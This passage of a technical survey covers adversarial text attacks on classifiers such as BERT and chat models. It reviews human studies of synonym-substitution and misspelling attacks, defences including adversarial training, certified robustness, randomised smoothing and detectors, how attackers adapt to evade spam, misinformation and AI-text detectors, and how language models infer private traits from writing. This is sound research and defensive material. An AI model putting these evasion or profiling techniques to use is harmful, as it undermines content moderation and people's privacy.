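One study collected 100 substitutions from each of four attacks and showed people each one in a short stretch of the surrounding text. People rated how far they agreed that the change kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, and a substitution counted as acceptable if its average score was at least 5, "somewhat agree". By that standard, 24% of TextFooler's substitutions were acceptable, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

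An altered text usually contains several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every one of them is acceptable. If $v$ is the share of acceptable substitutions and $p(i)$ is the share of altered texts with $i$ substitutions, the share of valid texts is roughly

$$\sum_i p(i)\, v^i$$

For TextFooler, $v$ is 0.24. A text with one substitution therefore has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 6% chance, and a text with five has less than one chance in a thousand. Averaged over all of TextFooler's successful attacks, the chance is about 4%, and nearly all of that comes from texts with one or two substitutions.

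The formula treats the substitutions as independent, which they are not, although Hauser and colleagues argue that this probably makes the estimate too generous. The larger issue is that they measured whether each word kept its meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues measured whether the whole text kept its label. If "cast" becomes "ensemble" and "film" becomes "reel" in a favourable review, one substitution might score 4 out of 7 and make the whole text invalid by the first measure, even though nobody would doubt that the review is favourable. This is how Hauser and colleagues can count only 4% of TextFooler's texts as valid while readers in the other study correctly label 86% of them.

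The studies agree fairly well on how much of the meaning is preserved. TextFooler scored 3.28 out of 5, 3.47 out of 7 and 2.47 out of 4, all close to the middle of their scales.

### Studies with more favourable results

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) describes an attack that needs access to the model's internals. It finds the nearest point at which the classifier's label would change, then picks the WordNet synonym that moves the text furthest in that direction. It misled one film-review classifier 99% of the time while changing about 3% of the words.

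Five people labelled each of 100 altered film reviews and the 100 originals. The majority label was correct for 92% of the originals and 90% of the altered reviews. On short news items, where the attack replaced about 15% of the words, accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Accuracy probably fell less on film reviews partly because they are longer, at about 258 words each, which leaves readers plenty of other evidence of what the critic thought.

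The same people rated how similar each text was to the original, from 1 to 5. Altered film reviews scored 3.40. But when Meng and Wattenhofer gave them two identical reviews to compare, the average was only 4.13, so people were not reading long texts closely enough for the scores to be very informative.

Some favourable conclusions depend on how the researchers describe their numbers. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, added a misleading sentence to a text without changing the rest. In a study with 533 online workers, human accuracy at judging reviews fell from 95% to 82%. Wang and colleagues say that human performance was "barely affected", but the error rate more than tripled.

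The wording of the question matters too. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so they asked about meaning directly. Even when asked about meaning, many workers in a pilot study by Hauser and colleagues agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved it, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser's team added a warning and an example before the main study.

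### How many of the synonyms are synonyms

The verb "recommend" has two senses in WordNet. The right synonym is "commend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" or "advocate" in "the agent recommends that you stay at home". An attack that pools the synonyms of both senses may produce "I highly urge it".

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS had made in news items to mislead BERT. Only 20% used a synonym for the sense the word had in the text. 75% used a synonym for a different sense, and about 4% used another form of the same word, such as a different tense.

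Other sources of candidates did worse. For each word, Chiang and Lee took the 30 best candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and the 30 best from BERT, which filled in a gap left in place of the word. On average, the embeddings supplied 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word, and BERT supplied 0.08. About 27 to 29 of each 30 were not synonyms, opposites or other forms of the word.

The 20% figure depends on a program's choice of sense for each word and on WordNet's list of synonyms. WordNet lists few synonyms, so some of the other candidates were probably acceptable, and some senses overlap so much that a synonym for the wrong sense would still read well. The share of real synonyms could therefore be higher. But the result fits the ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues, in which people gave PWWS's word pairs 3.83 out of 7 on their own and 2.70 in context.

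### Why similarity scores miss negation and changed facts

The weakness of the sentence encoders that attacks use as filters is easiest to see with a deliberately crude one, which averages the embeddings of the words. Suppose a sentence has 20 words whose embeddings have equal length and nothing in common. If an attacker replaces $k$ of them with unrelated words, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{20 - k}{20}$$

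Replacing any one word gives a similarity of 0.95. Replacing "not" therefore lowers the score no more than replacing an adjective, and a limit of 0.85 would accept a sentence with three randomly chosen words replaced. Real encoders take account of word order and context, but Chiang and Lee found much the same behaviour in them. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The average stayed above roughly 0.80 even with several common words inserted at random, and many attacks set their limit at 0.85 or lower. Their explanation is that developers rarely train encoders to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

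TextFooler can change a text's meaning by replacing a negative word. One review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", which removed the criticism. BERT then labelled the review positive with 99.8% confidence, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack, yet Hauser and colleagues' readers still gave its substitutions the lowest scores. Checking individual words helps more with opposites than checking whole sentences. In Chiang and Lee's test, counter-fitted embeddings separated synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, though they were poor at separating the right sense of a word from the wrong one.

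Changes in meaning matter most when the label depends on a fact. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack entered in a contest to mislead misinformation detectors. The attack replaces words with substitutes from a masked language model and can also delete words. It succeeded more than 99% of the time overall, and its automatic similarity scores on fact-checking were above 0.8 out of 1. When the contest's judges compared a sample of its fact-checking texts with the originals, they found that 7% kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. According to the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, at least two people judged each pair, with a third if they disagreed. Nearly all the texts in the sample targeted a classifier hardened against attacks, so attacks on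 easier targets might have kept the meaning more often.

A better check is to test whether each text follows from the other. "The minister signed the order" does not follow from "the minister did not sign the order", however many words they share. *D-Judge* (2026) compared this kind of check with embedding similarity on 100 rewritten chatbot answers and found that this check agreed better with human judges. People thought that 90% of the rewrites it accepted gave the same usable information as the original. A weakness is that the model performing the check is also a text classifier, and TextFooler and the genetic attack have both misled models that do this task.

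Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee put wrong verb forms into 1,039 correct news items, an average of 4.37 per item, but LanguageTool, a popular checker, found only 0.97 errors per item.

### Stricter limits, fewer successes

Morris and colleagues used their readers' answers to set new limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between words to 0.9 and between sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Readers then gave the altered reviews an average of about 4 out of 5 for preserving meaning, and found the alterations harder to spot. But the attack success rate fell from between 85% and 95% on five tasks to between 5% and 15%.

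The limit on individual words caused most of the drop in the success rate. Without it, the rate rose back to between 53% and 87%. Removing the limit on sentences instead raised the rate to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

Hauser and colleagues tightened the limits in steps. They also found a loophole. The version of TextFooler they tested compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original, so a text can drift a long way through small changes that each pass the check. These are the success rates against BERT:

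| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 89% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous version | 85% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 23% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 12% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 8% | 11% |

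Closing the loophole cut the success rate on news from 85% to 25% without changing the threshold at all.

A claim such as "TextFooler succeeds 87% of the time" therefore means that the attack usually finds a text that passes its own filters and changes the label, not that 87% of reviews have a close paraphrase that misleads BERT. Rankings of attacks can also mislead when the attacks work under different limits. TextFooler had seemed better than the genetic attack, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often, at 95% against 91% with loose limits and 12% against 11% with strict ones.

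The strict figures correct the old ones only approximately. Hauser and colleagues point out that Morris and colleagues' limits also reject many substitutions that readers had approved, which would make the true rate higher. But an average rating of 4 can also include texts that some readers thought had changed. Both studies support the claim that BERT resists careful synonym substitution most of the time. Because they let the attacker swap only single words, they don't show whether it resists misspellings or whole rewritten sentences.

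### Misspelled words

Unlike BAE's fluent substitutes, misspellings are easy to see but leave the meaning and the label intact if readers can recover the original word. Morris and colleagues say that misspellings preserve meaning only under this condition. Readers can easily correct a single swapped letter in a long word, but they may not be able to correct a news item that is three-quarters misspelled, which DeepWordBug's limit allows. Nobody had tested that attack on readers when Dyrmishi and colleagues made their count.

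They left character edits out of their study, arguing that people notice them easily and spell-checkers can reverse them. But a reader who notices a misspelling may think the writer was careless or joking rather than suspect tampering, because people make typing errors and the spellings that ANTHRO collects came from real posts.

### Language models as judges

Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested this on 529 pairs of original and edited reviews that people had already judged. The open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority on 92% of pairs, about as often as a single person did. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, agreed on 77% to 84%, and most of its disagreements came from reporting changes in meaning that people had not. Filtering with both models removed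 most of the planted errors, such as reversed opinions, but also half of the edits that people considered correct.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a model judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the two people was 0.68 and 0.64, and their agreement with each other was 0.63. By this measure, the model was as good a judge as either person. The modest scores also suggest that careful readers differ on whether two texts have the same meaning.

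Weaker models can score text far too leniently. In *YESciEval* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave generous scores even to scientific summaries that the researchers had deliberately spoiled.

An attack may also mislead a language model used to judge whether the meaning has changed. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label short film reviews that their LBA attack had altered to mislead BERT. It labelled 91.5% of the originals correctly, but its labels were consistent for only 66% of the altered versions. The meaning of the rest may have changed, or GPT-4o may have made the same mistake as BERT, since the same attack can mislead GPT-4o directly. Human readers are needed to tell which explanation is right.

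Some recent studies with human judges report good results, but by looser standards than unchanged meaning. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three people checked 300 rewrites designed to evade detectors of AI-written text and judged at least 92% of them fluent and faithful to the topic, though a rewrite can stay on topic and still reverse a claim. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested whether people could find the altered paragraph in a scientific paper. Readers had trouble locating synonym substitutions even when they knew the paper contained an edit.

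### What the text has to achieve

Small changes in meaning may not matter to a spammer, as long as the offer remains clear and persuasive. An advertisement for cheap loans works just as well if "quick approval" becomes "easy approval". A strict test of meaning would reject that edit, even though the message is still spam and the filter has still missed it.

The reply has limits. Some of Sultana and colleagues' spam lost its links and phone numbers in the rewriting, so it could not sell anything. Appearance can also matter more to a spammer than to a researcher, because awkward wording is a familiar warning sign of phishing. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a fake news story that got past the detector after an attack changed a name to "Donald Hobo", but few readers would have believed it.

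Other purposes require other standards. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal copies of documents. People who read these copies know that someone has altered the file and do not mind, as long as they can follow the text. A student hiding plagiarism needs correct grammar and a style that does not arouse suspicion. Someone who alters a false claim to get it past a fact-checker has to keep it false, and changing a single word can make it true.

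An attack can succeed even when the changes to the text are visible. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found that readers recognised more than 86% of harmful messages in visibly altered texts that automatic filters almost always missed. Those texts would fail any test of whether they looked unaltered, but their intended readers could still read them.

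## How classifiers are defended, and what the defences guarantee

The operator of a spam filter can clean up text before classifying it, train the classifier on perturbed texts, prove that certain edits cannot change a label, or run a separate detector that flags suspicious texts. A company that profiles writers can use the same defences against people who try to mislead it.

### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

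Cleaning works best against edits that change a text's character codes but not its appearance. Unicode normalisation converts different versions of a character to a standard one. NFKC, a common form, changes full-width and mathematical bold letters into ordinary ones. It does not change a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as letters of different alphabets, and it leaves most invisible characters in place. The defender also needs a table of look-alikes and a filter for invisible characters.

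All these steps can damage legitimate text. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25. Removing accents turns the Spanish word "año" (year) into "ano" (anus). Removing invisible characters can break Persian words, which use one to separate their parts, and many emojis, which use another to join several symbols into one. Microsoft had a similar problem when its first rule against the 2026 phishing campaign caught flag emojis. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would garble a message in Russian, so a well-designed filter replaces them only in words that mix alphabets.

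A defender can also use software to read the words from a picture of the text, as Microsoft can do with email. This defeats invisible characters, direction codes and perfect look-alikes, but misspellings and synonyms still get through. Reading an image takes longer than reading character codes, and the software may misread ordinary text, such as by taking "rn" for "m".

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) recommends putting a word-recognition model in front of the classifier to correct misspellings. The model builds on an earlier design that represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. Swapping letters inside a word doesn't change this representation, so "funding" and "fudning" have the same one. "Form" and "from" also share a representation, so the model has to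 use the surrounding words to tell them apart.

Pruthi and colleagues found that the most accurate recognisers were not always the most robust. If a recogniser turns different misspellings of a word into many different words, an attacker can pick whichever one misleads the classifier. A cruder recogniser that gives the same output for most of the misspellings leaves the attacker fewer outputs to choose from, even if that output is sometimes wrong.

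Spelling correctors can also spoil names, slang and dialect, for instance by changing "Smyth" to "Smith". They have trouble with spellings that people invent on purpose. The combined ANTHRO and TextBugger attack succeeded about 90% of the time despite a corrector.

A more drastic way to clean text is to give similar words the same code, so that swapping one for another doesn't change what the classifier receives. *Robust Encodings* (2020) applies this idea to typos, and synonym encoding applies it to synonyms. The drawback is that if "superb", "great" and "decent" share a code, the classifier can no longer use them to tell strong praise from faint praise.

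Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, tested synonym encoding on a film-review classifier built as a convolutional network, an older and smaller kind of model than BERT. The encoding lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised its accuracy under the PWWS attack from 0.6% to 62.2%. Many of the attacks that still worked probably used WordNet synonyms that the encoding had not grouped together.

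### Training on perturbed texts

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss low on the training texts. Adversarial training makes the loss low on the worst permitted version of each text:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in S(x)} J(x', y; \theta)$$

$S(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the text $x$, including $x$ itself. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the version with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimum.

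The fast gradient sign method gives a rough answer to the inner problem for images in one step, but for text the defender has to search for changes as an attacker would, and repeat the search as the model changes. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar one, and calculated that the median review had $10^{31}$ permitted versions.

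Data augmentation avoids the search by adding some perturbed copies to the training data. In Jia and colleagues' test on film reviews, it raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 35%. It did much better on textual entailment, raising accuracy from 41% to 71%. This is probably because the attacker could change only one short sentence, so there were far fewer versions to cover.

Adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate on unaltered text, but the size of the drop varies. In tests by Bouri and colleagues, one version lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89.7% to 85.0%. Its accuracy at sorting Yahoo Answers questions by topic fell only from 72.6% to 72.5%.

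A more serious weakness is that the training covers only the perturbations in $S(x)$. Tamber and colleagues measured this weakness in a model that ranks search results. One attack made simple edits to an irrelevant passage, such as misspelling or duplicating words, until the model ranked it first. Another attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. It counted as a success if the passage's score rose at all.

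| Training | Success of simple edits | Success of inserted sentences | Ranking quality on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Combined | 80.8% | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on simple edits gave no protection against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text gave none against simple edits. Training on both, along with token swaps and shifts in embeddings, helped against both kinds of attack. None of the training made this model worse at ranking ordinary text.

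The 80.8% success rate was for an attacker who had up to 512 rounds and could test 256 candidates in each. Combined training slowed the attack but did not prevent it, raising the average number of rounds from 122 to 273, with failed attacks counted as 512. Tamber and colleagues warn that models can seem more robust than they are when researchers test them with fewer attempts.

### Proving that no listed substitute works

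Certified robustness requires a proof that covers every permitted version of a text, because even a long search can miss an adversarial example.

The proof is easy for a classifier that adds up word weights and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose the review is "great fun film" and each word has two permitted substitutes (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Weight | Weights of substitutes | Lowest weight |
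|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.4 | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| fun | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.0 | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.3 | | 0.2 |

Each word has three choices, so the review has 27 versions. Adding the lowest weight at each position gives the lowest possible total, so the defender does not need to test them all. That total is 0.2, so all 27 versions are positive and the label is certified.

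Suppose the classifier also adds a constant, or bias, of −0.3 to every score. The original review still scores well above zero, at 2.0, but the worst version scores −0.1. The certificate therefore fails, and an attacker who makes all three of the worst substitutions will flip the label.

Even a valid certificate covers only the listed substitutes. If the earlier classifier without the bias gives any word it doesn't recognise a weight of zero, an attacker can misspell "great" and "fun" and replace "film" with its worst substitute, bringing the total to −0.2. The classifier then labels the review negative. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't cover this attack because the misspellings were not on the list.

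The list can also allow too many substitutes. Jia and colleagues based theirs on the substitutes in the 2018 genetic attack. These come from counter-fitted embeddings, and Chiang and Lee found that most are not true synonyms. If a substitute changes the meaning of a review, a certified classifier may be guaranteed to keep a label that is no longer right.

Jia and colleagues used interval bounds because neural networks do more than add up weights. For each number in a word's embedding, they found the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. They then calculated the lowest and highest values that each later step of the network could produce, ending with the loss. If the highest possible loss still corresponds to a correct label, no combination of substitutes can change that label.

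These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a word's embedding is (1, 0) and its only substitute's is (0, 1). The calculation lets each number range from 0 to 1, so it also includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), which belong to neither word. If the next step adds the two numbers, the true sum is always 1, but the calculated range is 0 to 2. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that a successful attack exists.

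Jia and colleagues made the ranges narrower by training the network to reduce a weighted average of its ordinary loss and its highest possible loss. Accuracy under attack on film reviews reached 75%, compared with 35% for data augmentation. But in tests by Bouri and colleagues, interval-bound training lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%.

The ranges also widen with every layer of a network. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too wide to be useful for BERT.

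### Taking a vote over random copies

Randomised smoothing works with large models because it needs only the classifier's outputs. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and uses the most common label. Changing a few words of the original alters the mixture of copies only slightly, so the most common label stays the same if its majority is large enough.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, made the copies by replacing each word with one drawn at random from a list of related words. Let $p_A$ be the share of copies that receive the correct label and $p_B$ the share that receive the next most common one. The label is certified if

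$$p_A - p_B > 2\left(1 - \prod_i q_i\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the smallest share of word $i$'s list that also appears in the list of one of its synonyms. If "great" and "superb" have the same list, $q_i$ is 1 and swapping them does not affect the vote.

For example, suppose 90% of the copies of a review are positive and 10% are negative, so the left side is 0.8. If four words in the review have an overlap of 0.9 and the rest overlap completely, the right side is 0.69 and the label is certified. With five such words, the right side is 0.82 and the label is not certified.

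A long review may have hundreds of replaceable words, so the lists have to be almost identical. Ye and colleagues achieved this by adding synonyms of synonyms, and so on, to each list, up to 100 words. If a whole chain of synonyms fits within that limit, every word in it has the same list.

Longer lists can allow more texts to be certified, but they reduce accuracy. With lists of up to 20 words, a convolutional network labelled 88.5% of unaltered film reviews correctly, but only 65.6% of reviews were certified. With up to 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With up to 1,000 words, they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%, presumably because the copies no longer resembled the original.

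The method also worked with BERT. An undefended BERT was 91% accurate on film reviews but only 20.1% accurate under TextFooler, whereas the smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Certified accuracy is the share of all test texts that have a correct label and a certificate, so no attack limited to the listed synonyms could push accuracy below it. However, the defender estimates the shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a random sample of copies, so there is a small chance, such as 1%, that a certificate is wrong. The defender also has to run BERT many times for each text.

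Later researchers got less impressive results from SAFER. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises it for connecting unrelated words through its chains, and reports that SAFER gained some robustness only when its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method has a certified accuracy of 76.45% on film reviews, reportedly better than the earlier methods it was tested against. This is lower than Ye and colleagues' figure, probably because the two papers permit different substitutes, so certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare.

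### Hiding words instead of replacing them

RanMASK, which Zeng, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes its copies of a text by hiding randomly chosen words. An altered word cannot affect how the classifier labels a copy in which it is hidden. *RobustMask* (2025) explains that the few altered words still visible in a copy are usually not enough to mislead the classifier.

Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy shows $s$ of them, and the attacker changes $d$. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

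$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

No label's share of the vote can change by more than $\Delta$. If a text has 20 words, each copy shows four of them and the attacker changes two words, $\Delta$ is 0.37. A label with 95% of the vote then keeps at least 58%, a majority, so it is certified. If the attacker changes three words, $\Delta$ is 0.51 and the label might keep only 44%, so it is not certified.

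This proof needs no list of synonyms. It covers any replacement for up to two words, including misspellings and words with hidden characters, but it doesn't cover added or deleted words.

*MaskPure* (2024) gives results for RanMASK on news topics. The last column shows how many words an attacker can change in any way while more than half of the texts keep a correct, certified label:

| Words hidden | Accuracy | Certified word changes |
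|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

News items of this kind average 43 words, so at the highest rate each copy shows about four, which is often enough to recognise a sports story. But a larger certificate is not always better, because a film review may depend on a single "not", and a classifier that kept its label whatever happened to that word would be wrong.

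### Two newer methods

Bouri and colleagues' own method, S-GBT, trains a network so that its output changes slowly and smoothly as the embeddings change. It extends their group's earlier method, GBM, which limits the slope of the output. S-GBT also limits the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. If $M_j$ is the steepest slope for embedding entry $j$, $T_{jk}$ is the largest curvature for entries $j$ and $k$, and a substitution shifts entry $j$ by $\delta_j$, then the output changes by at most

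$$\sum_j M_j |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{jk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|$$

The formula is valid, but adding the second sum only loosens the guarantee. The first sum is enough because $M_j$ already limits the slope everywhere. Any benefit from the second sum has to come from its effect on training.

Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on questions from Yahoo Answers. That is really the accuracy under one attack, the particle swarm, on 1,000 questions that the network had labelled correctly beforehand. It is not the share of questions for which they proved that no substitution works. These are their results for a convolutional network:

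| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered questions | Accuracy under the swarm attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| Synonym encoding | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| Adversarial training | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Interval bounds | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% |

S-GBT got many more questions wrong before the attack, and the last column leaves those out. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all questions that the network would label correctly under attack. That share is 57% for S-GBT and 49% for GBM, so S-GBT's lead shrinks from 23 points to eight.

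It may not exist. Every other defence has a lower figure in the last column than in the middle one, as it would if those figures covered all questions. If they do, GBM's 67.3% should be compared with S-GBT's 57%.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapted smoothing to chat models. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The software then makes 1,000 copies by replacing random words with synonyms, and discards copies whose meaning seems to differ from the main group's. The chat model labels the remaining copies.

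Wang and colleagues report their main results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They summarise certified accuracy by the average number of word changes that the certificate allows. This average was 1.58 for short film reviews and 3.51 for news items, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts.

There are two reasons to doubt this guarantee. First, it applies to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text and may affect which words survive the shortening. Second, the proof assumes that when all the changed words are among those replaced, the original and the attacked text produce identical copies. This is generally false here, because the software replaces a word with one of its synonyms, and the attacker's word may have different synonyms from the original. The assumption would hold if the software chose replacements using only the other words.

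CluCERT did help against real attacks. When Vicuna, an open chat model, classified news items, TextBugger attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time with CluCERT as the defence and 47.1% with RanMASK.

### Detecting altered texts

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags suspicious texts, perhaps for a person to check. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of the same name that uses ELECTRA, a language model that Google trained to spot words that another model had replaced. The detector hides the five tokens that ELECTRA ranks as most suspicious, then flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original label changes by more than about 0.3.

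In one example, an attack on a sports story made the classifier 63% confident that the story was about science and technology. With the suspicious words hidden, the classifier was 98% confident that the story was about sport. Some substitutions were easy to spot, such as "hoax battalion leiter" for "fraud squad chief".

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on three datasets against four word-level attacks on BERT, including Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard detected 96.3% to 100% of the altered texts. It is also quick, because it queries the classifier only twice per text.

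However, a 10% false-alarm rate is high for a website. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 posts are adversarial examples. The detector would catch about 98 of them but also flag 9,990 ordinary posts, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

Honest text can also contain edits that researchers associate with attackers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors of AI-written text, notes that people routinely correct their grammar with software, change the formatting or introduce invisible characters. Earlier tests had mostly edited only the AI-written texts. With the human texts edited too, the reported gains in robustness disappeared, and in the worst case the detectors misclassified all the edited human texts.

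Tuck and Verma (2026) presented another detector in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* at AAAI, a major AI conference. The detector hides up to 20 important words one at a time and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves. On average, the embedding moved 1.9 times as far for adversarial examples as for ordinary texts. A small network is trained on labelled examples to recognise the pattern.

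The paper's summary gives a detection accuracy of over 85%. The average over 18 tests was 88.5%, but five results were below 85%, and the lowest was 75.5%. The detector's performance also depends on its training data. When Tuck and Verma trained it on DeepWordBug's misspellings, it scored 0.943 out of 1 on further misspellings but 0.649 on BERT-Attack's word swaps. Unlike RTD-Guard, it needs access to the classifier's internals.

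### Attacks on the detector itself

An attacker can also make a detector useless by causing false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that inserts words suggested by BERT next to important words in a text. It looks for insertions that set off the detector while the classifier still gives the correct label. A moderator who sees many false alarms may stop trusting the detector or switch it off, and real attacks can then get through.

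Rusert tested the attack on three older detectors and four datasets. Detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, while the classifiers usually became more accurate. Three people then judged whether texts had been attacked. Their majority judgement matched the detector's for 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 41% of those altered by RedHerring.

These alarms can be counted as false because the classifier labelled the texts correctly, and a moderator mainly wants to know whether the label is wrong. The term is debatable, though, because a program had altered the texts.

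A simple fix is to ignore the detector's alarm when the classifier is more than about 90% confident. For one detector, this raised accuracy on RedHerring's texts from 34.9% to 82.6% but lowered the share of PWWS's texts it caught from 96.8% to 88.9%. Rusert also retrained a detector on RedHerring's texts and attacked it again with RedHerring. The retrained detector's accuracy improved by only 5 to 9 points and stayed below 17%.

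### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Running the attack again on the retrained detector was the right test, because real attackers adapt. They can read published papers or learn how a service behaves by sending it messages. A defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it may fail soon after it goes into use.

The confidence check shows how this could happen. PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, often while the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is still low. An attacker who knows about the check can keep replacing words until that confidence exceeds 90%, and the software will then ignore the alarm.

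RTD-Guard has a similar weakness in principle. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the classifier, but do not discuss one who knows the detector. Such an attacker could run a copy of ELECTRA, which is public, and reject any substitution that it flags. The attacker could also check that the classifier still gives the wrong label when the five most suspicious tokens are hidden. These extra conditions would make adversarial examples harder to find, but the published detection rates do not show how much harder. Tuck and Verma likewise tested their detector on attacks aimed only at the classifier.

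Attackers can also adapt to cleaning if they know how it works. An attacker who knows which spelling corrector a website uses can search for misspellings that the corrector turns into the wrong word, and one who knows the website's table of look-alike letters can pick a letter that is missing from the table.

A valid certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, because the proof covers every permitted edit. The attacker will then look for edits the proof does not cover, such as a misspelling when it covers only synonyms, or an extra sentence when it covers only replaced words.

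## What text reveals about its writer, and how perturbations help privacy attackers

A company that profiles writers relies on people revealing more than they intend. The topics people choose give clues to their occupation and age. Someone who posts about thesis deadlines is probably a student, and someone who asks about pension rules is probably not a teenager. Spelling and dialect give clues to where a writer is from. "Colour" suggests a writer from outside the United States, and sentences that end in "la" or "leh" suggest Singapore.

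One fact about a writer can also imply another. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with invented comments closely based on real Reddit posts. One commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. A Swiss writer had to do "RS" before university; RS is military recruit school, which is compulsory only for men. Another writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade, which gives their age to within about a year.

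Other clues have little to do with content. People differ in how often they use function words such as "the", "of" and "but", and they rarely notice their own habits. Stylometry measures such habits, including sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of short strings of letters. Researchers use it to guess a writer's traits or work out who wrote an anonymous text.

Style alone seems to reveal something about a text's writer. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that language models that polish a text keep its core content but make its style more like everyone else's. The researchers also determined writers' personal traits less accurately from the edited versions, according to a press summary, Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026).

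### Learned correlations and reasoning from clues

A trained profiler relies on correlations in its training data. If women in that data write "so excited" more often than men, the phrase raises the score for "female" in any later text that contains it. This works even if nobody can explain the pattern, but training requires labelled examples for each trait, and the profiler may do badly on writing unlike those examples.

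A large language model can infer personal details without labelled examples. The attacker pastes in someone's posts, asks where the writer lives and instructs the model to reason step by step. If its training data explained hook turns, the model can connect the phrase with Melbourne even if no labelled profile mentioned one. A small edit, such as changing "nasty intersection" to "horrible intersection", may shift the score of a profiler trained on labelled examples, but the language model can still infer the location from the hook turn.

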